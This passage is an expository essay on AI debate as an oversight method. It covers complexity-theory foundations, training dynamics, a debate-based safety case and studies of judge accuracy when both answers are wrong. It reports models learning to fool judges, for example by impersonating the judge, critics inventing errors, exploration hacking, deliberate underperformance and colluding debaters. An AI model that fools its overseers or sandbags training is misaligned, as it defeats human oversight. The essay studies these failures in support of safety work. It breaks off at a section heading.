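Complexity theorists call this kind of contest a refereed game. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) describes a verifier with limited computing power who talks with two provers of unlimited power about a statement. The yes-prover tries to make the verifier accept the statement, and the no-prover tries to make the verifier reject it. Neither prover sees the other's messages, whereas in AI debate both sides usually read the whole transcript.

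Two conditions define a refereed game with error ε. Write *Y* for a yes-prover and *N* for a no-prover.

- Completeness: if the statement is true, ∃*Y* ∀*N*: Pr(the verifier accepts) ≥ 1 − ε.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, ∃*N* ∀*Y*: Pr(the verifier rejects) ≥ 1 − ε.

Whichever side is true, there is a good prover for that side who almost always wins, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee covers every game that prover plays, but not games in which a worse debater defends the true side, because a winning strategy can exist without either debater using it.

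Suppose the statement is true and ε is 1%. With the good yes-prover, the verifier accepts at least 99% of the time, no matter how well the opponent lies. With a yes-prover who overlooks things, the verifier might accept 90% of the time, 10% of the time, or never, without contradicting the theorem.

In a refereed game, the provers argue over a single yes-or-no statement, so one of them always has the true side. The debate between 9 and 7 doesn't have this form. If the statement is "there are 9 primes up to 20", Bob has the true side in denying it. The guarantee requires him to attack the lower half, and if he attacks the upper half instead, he is arguing the true side badly.

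### One prover can be enough

An interactive proof has a verifier and a single prover who always argues for accepting the statement. Gutoski (2005), in *Short Quantum Games*, gives these conditions alongside those for refereed games. With *P* for the prover and the same error on both sides, they are:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, ∃*P*: Pr(the verifier accepts) ≥ 1 − ε.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, ∀*P*: Pr(the verifier accepts) ≤ ε.

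Here soundness begins with "for all". No prover, whether lying or sincerely mistaken, can get a false statement accepted except with small probability.

For example, suppose someone says that two brands of cola taste different, and a friend who can't taste any difference wants to test this. The friend secretly flips a coin to choose which brand to pour, then asks which it is. If the colas taste the same, the taster can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is less than one in a million. The friend doesn't need to trust the taster or hear from anyone who disagrees.

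Acceptance in an interactive proof is an absolute verdict. The verifier learns less from a rejection, just as two colas may differ even if a particular taster can't tell them apart. If a verifier asked two incompetent provers for a proof of a statement and then for a proof of its negation, they would probably prove neither, but in a refereed game one of them would win.

| Model | Problems it can decide | Needed to accept a true statement | Needed to reject a false statement |
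|---|---|---|---|
| Written proof | NP | A prover who finds the proof | No honest prover |
| Interactive proof | PSPACE | A good prover | No honest prover |
| Debate with public statements | PSPACE | A good yes-debater | A good no-debater |
| Refereed game with private messages | EXP, or PSPACE with a single parallel round | A good yes-prover | A good no-prover |

EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and theorists widely believe it is larger.

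A public debate and an interactive proof can decide the same problems, so the second debater doesn't expand what can be decided, but the two methods have different requirements. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) point out in *Outsourcing Computation* that even an honest prover in a classical interactive proof must do a great deal of computation. These proofs usually rely on arithmetization, which turns a computation into equations between polynomials. That requires an explicit description of the computation, and nobody has one for a person's judgement about which vacation sounds better. Debate doesn't need such a description. The verifier in an interactive proof also has to make random choices, like the friend's coin flips, while the judge in the prime-counting debate doesn't.

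### Two lawyers, one of them truthful

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz made the assumption explicit in *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (1990, presented in 1988). Their verifier consults several all-powerful "oracles". At least one is trustworthy and at least one cheats, but the verifier doesn't know which. They compare this to a court where two lawyers know a case thoroughly and the judge has little time. The lawyer whose client the facts favour wants the judge to learn them, and the other wants to mislead the judge.

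The paper skips the case where fewer than half of the oracles cheat, since the verifier could then take a majority vote. It shows that one truthful oracle is enough for the verifier to settle any question in PSPACE.

The simplest protocol handles questions in NP. The verifier asks every oracle for a witness, a piece of evidence that proves the answer is yes. If any oracle sends a valid one, the verifier answers yes, and otherwise it answers no. Suppose the question is whether 91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. If an oracle sends 7, its honesty doesn't matter because the verifier can do the division. If no oracle finds a divisor, the verifier concludes that 91 is prime. That inference would be sound if one of the oracles were truthful and all-powerful, but here the conclusion is false because none of them knew the right answer.

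For harder questions, they have the oracles play a board game. Take a position from which White can force a win.

1. The verifier asks two oracles who wins from this position. If they agree, the verifier stops and accepts their answer.
2. If they disagree, the oracle that said White plays White, and the other plays Black.
3. The verifier checks that each move is legal and believes whichever oracle wins.

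Feige and colleagues justify the last step by noting that the truthful oracle must have picked the winning side and made the best moves. If the oracle playing White picks the right side but then blunders, the verifier wrongly concludes that Black had a winning position. If both oracles say "Black" at the start, the verifier believes them without seeing any moves.

With more than two oracles, the verifier pairs oracles that disagree and removes the loser of each game. A truthful oracle never loses, so it survives however many cheaters there are. But if no oracle is truthful, the process still ends with one survivor, or several that agree, and the verifier accepts their answer.

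Feige and Kilian extended the theory in the 1990s. Gutoski credits them with showing that refereed games with private messages can decide every problem in EXP, and that games with one parallel round decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Both results keep the same kind of guarantee, in which a good prover for the true side beats every opponent.

### Checking rented computers

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) turned the idea into a working system. A client with a weak computer rents several cloud servers to run the same program. The client is sure to find the correct output as long as at least one server is honest, meaning it runs the program correctly and answers the client's questions truthfully.

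If the servers report different outputs, the client searches for the point where their computations diverged, halving the interval each time as in the prime-counting debate. The servers can't change their records of the computation during the search because they have committed to them with a collision-resistant hash, a short digital fingerprint that is practically impossible to forge. The client then checks one small step. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. The researchers built a prototype called Quin that worked on ordinary Windows programs.

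If the servers agree, the client accepts their output without checking it. This is safe when at least one server is honest, because the honest server's output is correct. But two servers with the same faulty processor can return the same wrong output, and the client will accept it.

The client can also accept a wrong output when the servers make different mistakes. Suppose a computation has 1,000 steps, and server A makes its first mistake at step 700 and server B at step 300. Their records differ from step 300 onward, so the search leads the client to step 300, where A is right and B is wrong. The client rejects B and accepts A's output, which is wrong because of the mistake at step 700. When both servers make mistakes at different steps, the client accepts the output of the server whose first mistake comes later.

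The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol for a restricted class of computations. If one server is honest, the protocol protects the client however much computing power a cheating server has. All the one-round protocols then known for a single server relied on limits to that server's computing power.

Kong and colleagues use payments instead of assuming an honest server. Two servers receive a modest fee if their reports match. If the reports differ, the client runs an arbitration like the search above and pays any winner much more. If two servers planned to submit the same false output, each would therefore have a reason to betray the other and report the truth. Kong and colleagues accept that the arbitration may give an arbitrary answer when both servers are dishonest, but design the payments so that rational servers avoid that situation.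 The design depends on the servers being able to run the program and get the right output whenever they choose, and a debater facing an open scientific question may have no such program.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Real AI systems don't have unlimited computing power, so a guarantee that relies on an all-powerful honest debater may be of little use. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, wanted the honest strategy to be affordable as well. Their main result, stated informally, covers any problem that a program, possibly one using randomness, can solve in *T* steps. For each such problem there is a debate with these properties:

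- The honest strategy takes on the order of *T* log *T* steps, only a little more than solving the problem directly.
- The number of human judgements stays constant, however large *T* is.
- The honest strategy wins with significantly higher probability, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

A simpler protocol, for a program that outputs 1 or 0, illustrates the idea. Debater A says that the output is 1 and describes the state of the program halfway through its run. Debater B says that the output is 0 and asks for the state at the midpoint of either the first or the second half. The debaters repeat this until A has described two consecutive states, which takes about 20 rounds for a run of a million steps. The verifier then checks that a single step of the program leads from one state to the other.

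Suppose the true output is 0, so A is wrong, and A's only false step is in the second half. An honest B has run the program, knows that A's midpoint is correct and asks about the second half. A careless B asks about the first half, where every state that A describes is correct, so the final check succeeds and A wins with a false output. The theorem holds against a liar with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't apply when the debater defending the true output hasn't run the program.

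Because the honest strategy takes less computation, a debater is more likely to be able to play it. But according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a later paper on a different protocol, doubly-efficient debate achieves this only for a more limited class of problems. The honest debater needs a procedure that solves the problem in a feasible number of steps. If neither debater has one because the science doesn't exist yet, neither can follow the honest strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open what happens when human judges get certain questions systematically wrong, which debaters could exploit.

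### Refereed Learning

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies the two-prover model to choosing between two AI models. In its example, a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, but finding the truth about even one case takes an expensive experiment. Two provers help the researcher, and at least one of them follows the protocol honestly.

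Call the models *h*₀ and *h*₁, and write *L*(*h*) for a model's average error. The definition requires that for every pair of models, whichever prover is honest and whatever the other does, the researcher's choice *h* satisfies

Pr[*L*(*h*) ≤ α · min(*L*(*h*₀), *L*(*h*₁)) + η] ≥ 1 − β

The numbers α and η set how much worse than the better model the choice may be, and β is the chance of failure. In the main result, α is 1 + ε for any ε above zero, and η is zero. The researcher needs to look up the truth only once, whereas comparable accuracy with a single prover would require looking it up for almost every possible input. The main result applies when each prediction is scored as right or wrong and all inputs are weighted equally. For other error measures and weightings, the guarantee loosens to a factor of 3 + ε.

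The honest prover may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with input length if it has no advance information about the models or the truth and can only query them.

The verdict is relative even with an honest prover. If one model is wrong 40% of the time and the other 60%, a protocol with α = 1.1 will almost certainly choose the first, which is better but still wrong 40% of the time.

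If both provers are wrong, the comparison can also fail. In a simpler protocol from the same paper that allows some additive error, the researcher sends both provers a random sample of inputs and asks them to report the truth and the models' predictions. If the reports differ anywhere, the researcher checks one of the differences and accepts the whole report from the prover who was right about it, including any errors in it.

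Suppose five of the sampled inputs have yes-or-no answers on which the models disagree. Model *h*₀ is right on the first four and *h*₁ on the fifth. The first prover misreports the answers to inputs 1 and 2, and the second misreports the answers to inputs 1, 2 and 3. Their reports differ only on input 3, so the researcher checks that one and finds that the first prover is right. But according to the first prover's full report, *h*₁ is right on three of the five inputs and *h*₀ on two. The researcher therefore chooses *h*₁, which is wrong on four of the five.

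Canetti and colleagues add that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both provers are merely strategic and have opposing goals. Part of their evidence is that real systems for delegating computation use these protocols and pay for truthful answers. In those systems, as in the payment scheme for two servers, a prover who wants the reward can find the right answer by running the program.

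## Whether training toward honesty makes the problem harmless

In the payment scheme for two servers, each server reports the truth because it can compute the right output and would lose money by lying. The hope behind AI debate is that training will similarly lead debaters to tell the truth. If it does, judges' poor handling of two wrong answers may not matter much, because trained debaters will rarely both be wrong.

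### The defence from optimal play

Barnes and colleagues use this argument to defend instructing the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater then loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that it lied. This makes judging easier, because spotting one clear lie takes less skill than weighing two long cases about unfamiliar physics.

They admit that the assumption may be false. But if the judge prefers an honest opponent more than half the time, whatever a dishonest debater tries, then honesty is a debater's best strategy for winning. What the judge does when both debaters lie "doesn't really matter, because it doesn't change the optimal play."

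They also write that they "haven't fully resolved what impacts this assumption might have for ML [machine learning] training". They worry that a judge might reliably reward complete honesty without rewarding a debater for lying somewhat less. Training works by small improvements, so debaters that start out dishonest might never become honest.

### What a right answer earns

A little arithmetic shows how strong the defence is. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and suppose a right answer beats a wrong one with probability *p*. Against a wrong answer, a right answer earns on average

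*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

If *p* is 80%, that comes to 0.6 per debate. The game is zero-sum, so wrong answers average 0 against each other, and so do right answers.

Now let *r* be the share of opponents that give the right answer.

- Being right earns (1 − *r*)(2*p* − 1) on average.
- Being wrong earns −*r*(2*p* − 1) on average.

The difference in expected reward between being right and being wrong is 2*p* − 1, whatever *r* is. So being right has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above one half, even if almost every opponent is wrong. The judge's choices between two wrong answers cancel out.

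But they cancel only on average, and some wrong answers do better than others. Suppose a question has one right answer and two tempting wrong ones, one plain and one slick. Each row of this table gives an answer's chance of winning.

| | Against plain | Against slick | Against right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| **Slick** | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| **Right** | 70% | 60% | 50% |

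If nearly all opponents give the plain answer, the right answer scores 0.4 per debate and the slick one scores 0.8, so training favours the slick answer. Once nearly all debaters give the slick answer, it scores 0 against itself while the right answer scores 0.2 against it, so training should then favour the right answer. Once most debaters give the right answer, neither wrong answer can beat it, so training still ends there despite the judge's bias toward the slick answer.

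This happy ending depends on four premises:

1. A debater can find the right answer.
2. The judge favours the right answer over every wrong one, including the slick one.
3. Training continues until it reaches the equilibrium, where no debater can gain by changing strategy alone.
4. People use the verdicts for training and don't rely on them to decide live cases.

### If no debater can find the right answer

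If neither debater can give the right answer, the slick wrong answer beats every other answer they can give. Both debaters settle on it, and this is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching.

Barnes and colleagues avoided such questions. They had tried one about the odd behaviour of a slinky, the coiled spring toy, but dropped it because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation for the behaviour, even though videos showed it clearly.

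The 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this premise matters. Their model's accuracy on new mathematics problems peaked at 74.7% with debate training and at 77.3% when rewards came from the answer key instead of a judge. So even with perfect judgment of final answers, the model got almost 23% of the problems wrong, and debate training added fewer than three percentage points of error. Most of the remaining mistakes were probably on problems that the model couldn't learn to solve under either reward.

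In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, the researchers had a model write 50 solutions and then favoured the ones that a weaker judge scored highly. In one test, they drew questions at random from those the model had answered correctly at least once, but not every time, in 50 attempts. The filter makes sense, because no selection method can find a right solution among 50 wrong ones. But it also excludes the questions that would violate the premise that the model can produce a right solution.

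### A judge who prefers some wrong answers

Judges in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues were 84% accurate, which would give a right answer an average payoff of 0.68. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 57.6% of human judges picked the true statement after a debate, and at that rate the average payoff would be only 0.15. Weaker AI judges had mixed results, and some became less accurate after a debate.

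The premise has to hold for each question, so average accuracy above one half isn't enough. A judge who is right 58% of the time overall might favour the right answer 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions and only 22% of the time on the rest. On that last quarter, training would teach debaters to give the wrong answer, and further training would reinforce this.

A single wrong answer that the judge prefers to the right one can be enough to keep training from leading debaters to the right answer. If the slick answer in the table beat the right one 60% of the time, instead of losing 60% of the time, debaters would settle on the slick answer. Three answers, one of them right, could also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the margins were equal, debaters at equilibrium would give each answer equally often and be right only a third of the time.

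Kenton and colleagues tried purely relative verdicts in a side experiment without a critic. The judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the preferred one received a reward of 1 and the other 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would keep the judge from being fooled by an incorrect one. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed solutions one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it involved no debate, but it is the most direct evidence here on what models learn from relative rewards.

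One likely cause is that in many of the pairs, both attempts were right or both were wrong. If a model is right 65% of the time, roughly where this one began, two independent attempts are both right 42% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time. So in more than half of the comparisons, the judge has to choose based on something other than correctness, such as style or confidence, which training then rewards. The actual share is probably higher, since two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

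Debaters may also struggle to learn how to make the truth convincing. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict on whether a solution was right, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded for that alone. It could therefore learn to recognise a wrong solution but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade.

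### Early training

Suppose the judge does favour the right answer and the debaters can find it, but at first each finds it only once in 1,000 tries. Both are wrong with probability 0.999², or about 99.8%. In 100,000 debates, that gives:

| Debaters' answers | Expected number of debates |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 99,800 |
| One right, one wrong | 200 |
| Both right | 0.1 |

If the right answer wins 80% of the time, it wins 160 of the 200 mixed debates and loses 40, a net gain of 120 wins. Now suppose that half of the wrong answers sound confident, the other half sound hesitant, and a confident answer beats a hesitant one 60% of the time. About 49,900 of the debates between wrong answers pair a confident answer with a hesitant one. Confident answers win 9,980 more of these debates than they lose, which is more than 80 times the right answer's net gain.

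The payoff analysis is still correct here. The right answer earns a debater about 0.6 on average, while a confident wrong answer earns about 0.1. But a model trained by trial and error can only learn from what it tries, and it tries confident wrong answers about 500 times as often. It may settle permanently on confident wrong answers before it has tried the right answer often enough to learn from it.

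Debates between two liars could still provide a useful training signal. One reader of Barnes and colleagues pointed out that if a debater loses as soon as the judge catches it in a lie, the more blatant liar will usually lose first. For example, if one debater tells a catchable lie in 30% of its statements and the other in 10%, the first is the only one caught in 27% of rounds and the second in 7%. Leaving aside rounds in which the judge catches both, the first debater loses 79% of the time.

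Training may therefore have a gradient toward honesty after all. The reader added that this depends on judges punishing lies about side issues, because a debater that can't defend a point will call it irrelevant. The gradient also rewards telling fewer detectable lies, which isn't the same as giving the right answer, since a debater that sincerely believes a false answer may tell no lies.

### Objections to the judge's instructions

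Alignment researchers argued in 2020 about whether any instructions to the judge could get debaters through this early stage. In one test case, a judge who can add only two numbers has to settle a dispute about the sum of a long list. A good debater states the sum of each half of the list, and the debate narrows to one addition the judge can check, as in the prime-counting debate.

Early in training, both debaters get these sums wrong, so the judge has no reason to believe either the sums or the objections to them. Since both are usually wrong, catching one in a mistake is weak evidence for the other. A debater that answers "92" and refuses to explain also gives its opponent less to attack. Critics objected that a judge who votes for whatever seems most likely to be true therefore gives debaters little reason to learn the method that makes debate work.

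The critics had the opposite worry about late training. If the first debater nearly always tells the truth, a sensible judge learns to trust it and to treat objections as probable lies, so nothing stops the first debater from lying again.

Defenders proposed that the judge treat an unchallenged claim as one that the debater could have defended in the time left. A debater that supports its answer then beats one that doesn't. If the support is false, the opponent can learn to challenge it, and the first debater then has to learn to give true support. But the defenders conceded that this assumption is false at the start of training. Even at the end, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither side expected to gain much from one. They also said it was still an open research question how much a judge can conclude from two defensible answers.

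This reply does better against lies than against shared ignorance, because neither debater will challenge a false belief that both hold.

### Keeping two answers apart

The same researchers discussed a problem that arises because both debaters are usually copies of one model. Asked the same question, they often give the same answer and have nothing to debate. If one goes first and picks the best answer, the other has to defend a worse one, and the judge can learn to distrust whoever goes second.

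Forcing the two answers apart in an even-handed way can be worse. Suppose the right answer to a counting question is 100, and the rules require the two answers to differ by at least 10 without favouring either debater. The debaters might settle on 95 and 105, so the rules would make both sides wrong even though the model could have given the right answer.

Defenders made two simpler suggestions. The first was to resample, drawing new answers until the two differ, or to move on to another question. The second was to add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied answers, and reduce it as training goes on. They added that if nearly every pair of answers agrees, training is probably finished. The critics replied that copies of a model may agree early, before they have found a good answer, but accepted that some version of these methods would probably work.

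Resampling works well only if the model is already accurate. If the model gives the right answer 90% of the time, exactly one debater is right in 18% of pairs, and both are wrong in only 1%. Once pairs with matching answers are removed, at least 94% of the remaining debates include the right answer. If the model is right only 10% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, exactly one debater is still right in 18% of pairs, but both are wrong in 81%, so only 18% of the remaining debates include the right answer.

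### What training runs have found

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to win debates improves judge accuracy. Its debaters argued for assigned answers, so the training could make them better at arguing but couldn't teach them to choose the right side. Newer experiments let the model choose its own answer.

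Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a version that had no critic. Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because the model was learning to fool the judge. It wrote comments that impersonated the judge, for example. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, since developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

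They also checked whether training had stabilized by matching solvers from one stage against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Both sides improved at first. After about 40% of the training steps, the results were fairly stable, with no clear sign that the two sides were cycling through strategies. This gives some support to the premise that training reaches an equilibrium, but about a quarter of the answers were still wrong after the results stabilized.

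Another of their tests comes close to the case that Barnes and colleagues set aside. They told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, and they used a weakened judge. Accuracy started much lower than in debates without these instructions, but training raised it to about the same peak. The solver learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, apparently because that was the easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, many of which the judge still believed.

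So two debaters told to mislead can still learn to give better answers under a judge who makes many mistakes. But this solver could already find many of the right answers, so training only had to stop it from withholding them. Kenton and colleagues call the instructions a fairly mild test. Their judge also ruled on one solution at a time, so the experiment supports training by debate more than relative verdicts.

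Good results also depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, it won almost every debate through length alone, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will end with the judge being fooled unless developers restrict the players in some way.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, had much less success. They trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% without a clear upward trend. The prover hardly changed during training, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. They conclude that the incentives at a game's equilibrium don't automatically become something models can learn.

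That conclusion is reasonable, but Guan and Hou's experiment is weak evidence about where successful training would lead, because the prover barely changed and so learned neither a good strategy nor a bad one. Most runs used a one-billion-parameter model and short debates, and Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the theory.

It is also unclear how much the competition between two improving debaters contributes. When Arcadia Alignment selected the solutions to programming tasks that the judge liked best, accuracy fell. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective critiques as well made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. The results may differ because a fixed critic is good enough until the solver learns the critic's blind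 spots, and Arcadia's method, which only picks from existing solutions, may not get that far.

### Accepting an error rate

If training never quite reaches perfect honesty, developers could ask how much dishonesty they can tolerate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes this approach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch shows what a developer would have to establish.

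The imagined system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy.
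2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so sincere mistakes count toward the error rate along with lies. Debates in which both sides are wrong can still occur, as long as they are rare enough that the resulting errors stay within the limit.

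Suppose ε is 1% and the agent takes 10,000 actions before the next reset. About 100 of these may be wrong. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a hostile and highly capable system had chosen it. To support the last claim, the developer would have to show that even 100 such errors couldn't add up to a disaster. This can work only where no single decision does much damage and retraining happens often, which rules out cases like the hospital with an intruder in its network.

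The first claim is the hardest to establish for a debater that rarely finds the right answer. Developers can observe that training has stopped improving the debaters, but this shows only that they have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help. Developers would observe the same thing if both debaters had settled on the slick wrong answer.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models haven't passed up strategies that would have earned much more reward. Their main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong objection that it doesn't want people to learn about. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that debate training removed deliberate underperformance more slowly when the judge was weaker or the debates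 were longer.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for missed strategies. Developers could draw many answers from a model they trust and check whether the best ones get much more reward than the trained model's answers. They could also freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward drops sharply, the opponent had been missing good objections. But Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees, which they call a major gap.

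These tests would also help with accidental failures, such as the debater that finds the right answer once in 1,000 tries. Buhl and colleagues admit they have no good evidence that ordinary training avoids getting stuck this way. If no available model can produce the right answer, more sampling and more training against a frozen opponent may both fail to find it, and the debaters would then seem to have explored everything worth exploring.

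### Verdicts on live cases

Even if training succeeded completely, it would justify trusting the trained model's answers, not a particular verdict. When the trained model is in use, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, the later turns and the judge. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver's answers improve.

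In training, a bad verdict is one noisy reward among many thousands, and good verdicts can outweigh it. But when someone uses a debate to choose a medical treatment or a response to a network intrusion, good verdicts in other debates may not make up for the harm from a bad one. If both proposed treatments are harmful and the judge picks the less harmful one, the patient still receives a harmful treatment, even if the debaters later learn to propose something better.

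Kenton and colleagues also warn that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win. Models that are already somewhat misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. To catch bad behaviour in live systems, they recommend training the models by debate first and then running a full debate on some cases.

Buhl and colleagues do rely on verdicts after training, but each verdict is about a single paper rather than which of two is better. A specially trained version of the model debates questions such as whether the agent's paper contains untrue claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate in a set. If a serious flaw had a 20% chance of going undetected in each debate, independently of the others, it would go undetected in all five debates of a set only about once in 3,000 times. But if the debaters share a blind spot,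 they may miss the flaw in all five debates for the same reason.

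## What judges do when both answers are wrong

Anyone who relies on debate verdicts needs to know how often judges accept a wrong answer when both are wrong. Most debate experiments can't show this because every pair includes one right answer. That makes scoring simple, since a judge who guesses gets 50% and researchers can measure how far a debate raises accuracy above that.

### Experiments with a right answer in every pair

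*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) is a large example, with more than a thousand hours of judging by people. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a text that only the debaters could read. With the most persuasive models as debaters, the judges' accuracy was:

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
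| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These are some of the best results for debate, but they depend on each pair containing a right answer. A judge who has to pick one of two wrong answers is always wrong. If a fifth of the pairs contained no right answer, the same human judges' accuracy would fall from 88% to about 70%, even if they were as skilled as before.

Even when a debater chooses its side, one debater can still end up defending the correct answer. In the "open debate" format from the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, one debater picks an answer and the other has to oppose it. There are only two options and one is correct, so if the first debater picks the wrong one, its opponent argues for the correct one.

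Carro and colleagues also used pairs with one true statement each. They required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, because they worried that models trained to be truthful might drift toward a shared position and express it in different words. They also asked people how confident they were after the debate. Across two groups of human judges, 61.3% of all judgments were correct. Among the 27.6% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were correct. People might also feel less sure when both statements are false, though this experiment didn't test that. If they do, low confidence could serve as a warning.

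### A test in which both debaters could lose

Elasky and Nakasako removed this restriction in their February 2026 study. Debaters wrote their own solutions, and the judge could pass or fail both. They let debaters choose their own positions partly to avoid encouraging models to argue for claims the models believe are wrong.

The study used two sets of tasks with answers a computer can check. These were the ARC-AGI visual puzzles and BigCodeBench+, a set of programming tasks produced in the study by repairing an existing benchmark. In the original benchmark, 171 of the 1,140 tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. A broken test can reject a good program, so a judge who correctly accepts the program appears to be wrong. After the repairs, the judges' measured accuracy rose by 20 to 25 percentage points.

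GPT-5-mini debated before the weaker GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B debated before Qwen3-4B. Elasky and Nakasako compared seven formats:

| Format | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Two-solution debate | Two solutions and an exchange between their authors |
| Two-solution consultancy | Two solutions, each with its author's speeches, but no exchange |
| Two solutions alone | Two solutions and no speeches |
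| One-solution debate | One solution and an exchange between its author and a critic |
| One-solution consultancy | One solution and its author's speeches |
| One solution alone | One solution and no speeches |
| Direct answer | Only the task, which the judge solves itself |

Each debate had two rounds of speeches. The debaters spoke at the same time and couldn't see each other's speeches until the round was over, so each had only one chance to reply.

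### Eleven percent against sixty-two

In the programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, the right verdict when both programs were wrong was to fail both. The judge did so 62% of the time under consultancy and 11% of the time under debate. In the other 89% of these debates, it accepted at least one wrong program.

The judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong programs it accepted, was 30% when it saw only the two programs, 39% under consultancy and 90% under debate. This rate includes wrong programs paired with a right one, but Elasky and Nakasako found that the difference between formats came mainly from rounds where both programs were wrong.

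The speeches in consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts that the judge would have given from the programs alone, and the speeches in debate changed 21%. Of the changes after a debate, 76% made the verdict less accurate. Debate therefore made about 16% of all verdicts less accurate and improved at most about 5%.

Elasky and Nakasako's published summary doesn't give the number of both-wrong rounds or a margin of error for the 11% and 62% figures. Both programs were right in 82% of rounds, so both were wrong in at most 18%. But the gap between the two figures is wide enough to detect in a small sample. With only 50 both-wrong rounds, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 5% to 23% for debate and 48% to 74% for consultancy.

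A bigger limitation is that these figures come from one judge, one debater model and one set of tasks. The wider results are similar but less dramatic. Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy under 16 conditions that varied in task, model, number of solutions and whether debaters could choose among several drafts of a speech. Verdicts were less accurate with debate in 11 conditions, about as accurate in four and more accurate in one. Of the eight conditions with two solutions, debate was significantly worse in six and not significantly different in the other two.

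Removing all the speeches left accuracy unchanged or improved it in nearly every condition. The judge did better when it saw a stronger model's solutions than when it solved the tasks itself, but the arguments about those solutions added no measurable benefit.

Elasky and Nakasako report that on the hardest questions, where most of the debaters' solutions failed, one-solution debate beat consultancy by 18.4 points on the accuracy of the answers. Consultancy still produced more accurate verdicts at every level of difficulty.

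### Separating debate from forced choice

Elasky and Nakasako let the judge fail both programs in all three two-solution formats, so the differences in its accuracy between those formats must come from what it read. If they had forced it to pick a winner, its accuracy on two wrong programs would have been zero in every format, whether or not debate had any effect.

The false positive rates show roughly how much each part of the debate contributed to the judge's errors. With no speeches, the judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions because it failed to spot the errors itself. One-sided speeches added 9 percentage points, and letting the debaters respond to each other added another 51.

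Forced choice is a separate problem that would remain even if debate didn't make judges more gullible. A judge told to choose between Sydney and Melbourne for Australia's capital can't answer Canberra. The problem also arises without debate, as in the side experiment where Kenton and colleagues rewarded the preferred of two solutions.

A judge's instructions can have an effect similar to forced choice. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructed its AI judges to assess how well each side argued and not to introduce arguments or evidence of their own. A judge that follows these instructions can't bring up Canberra, even if it could answer the question correctly on its own and is free to reject both sides.

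### Why debate might make wrong answers look right

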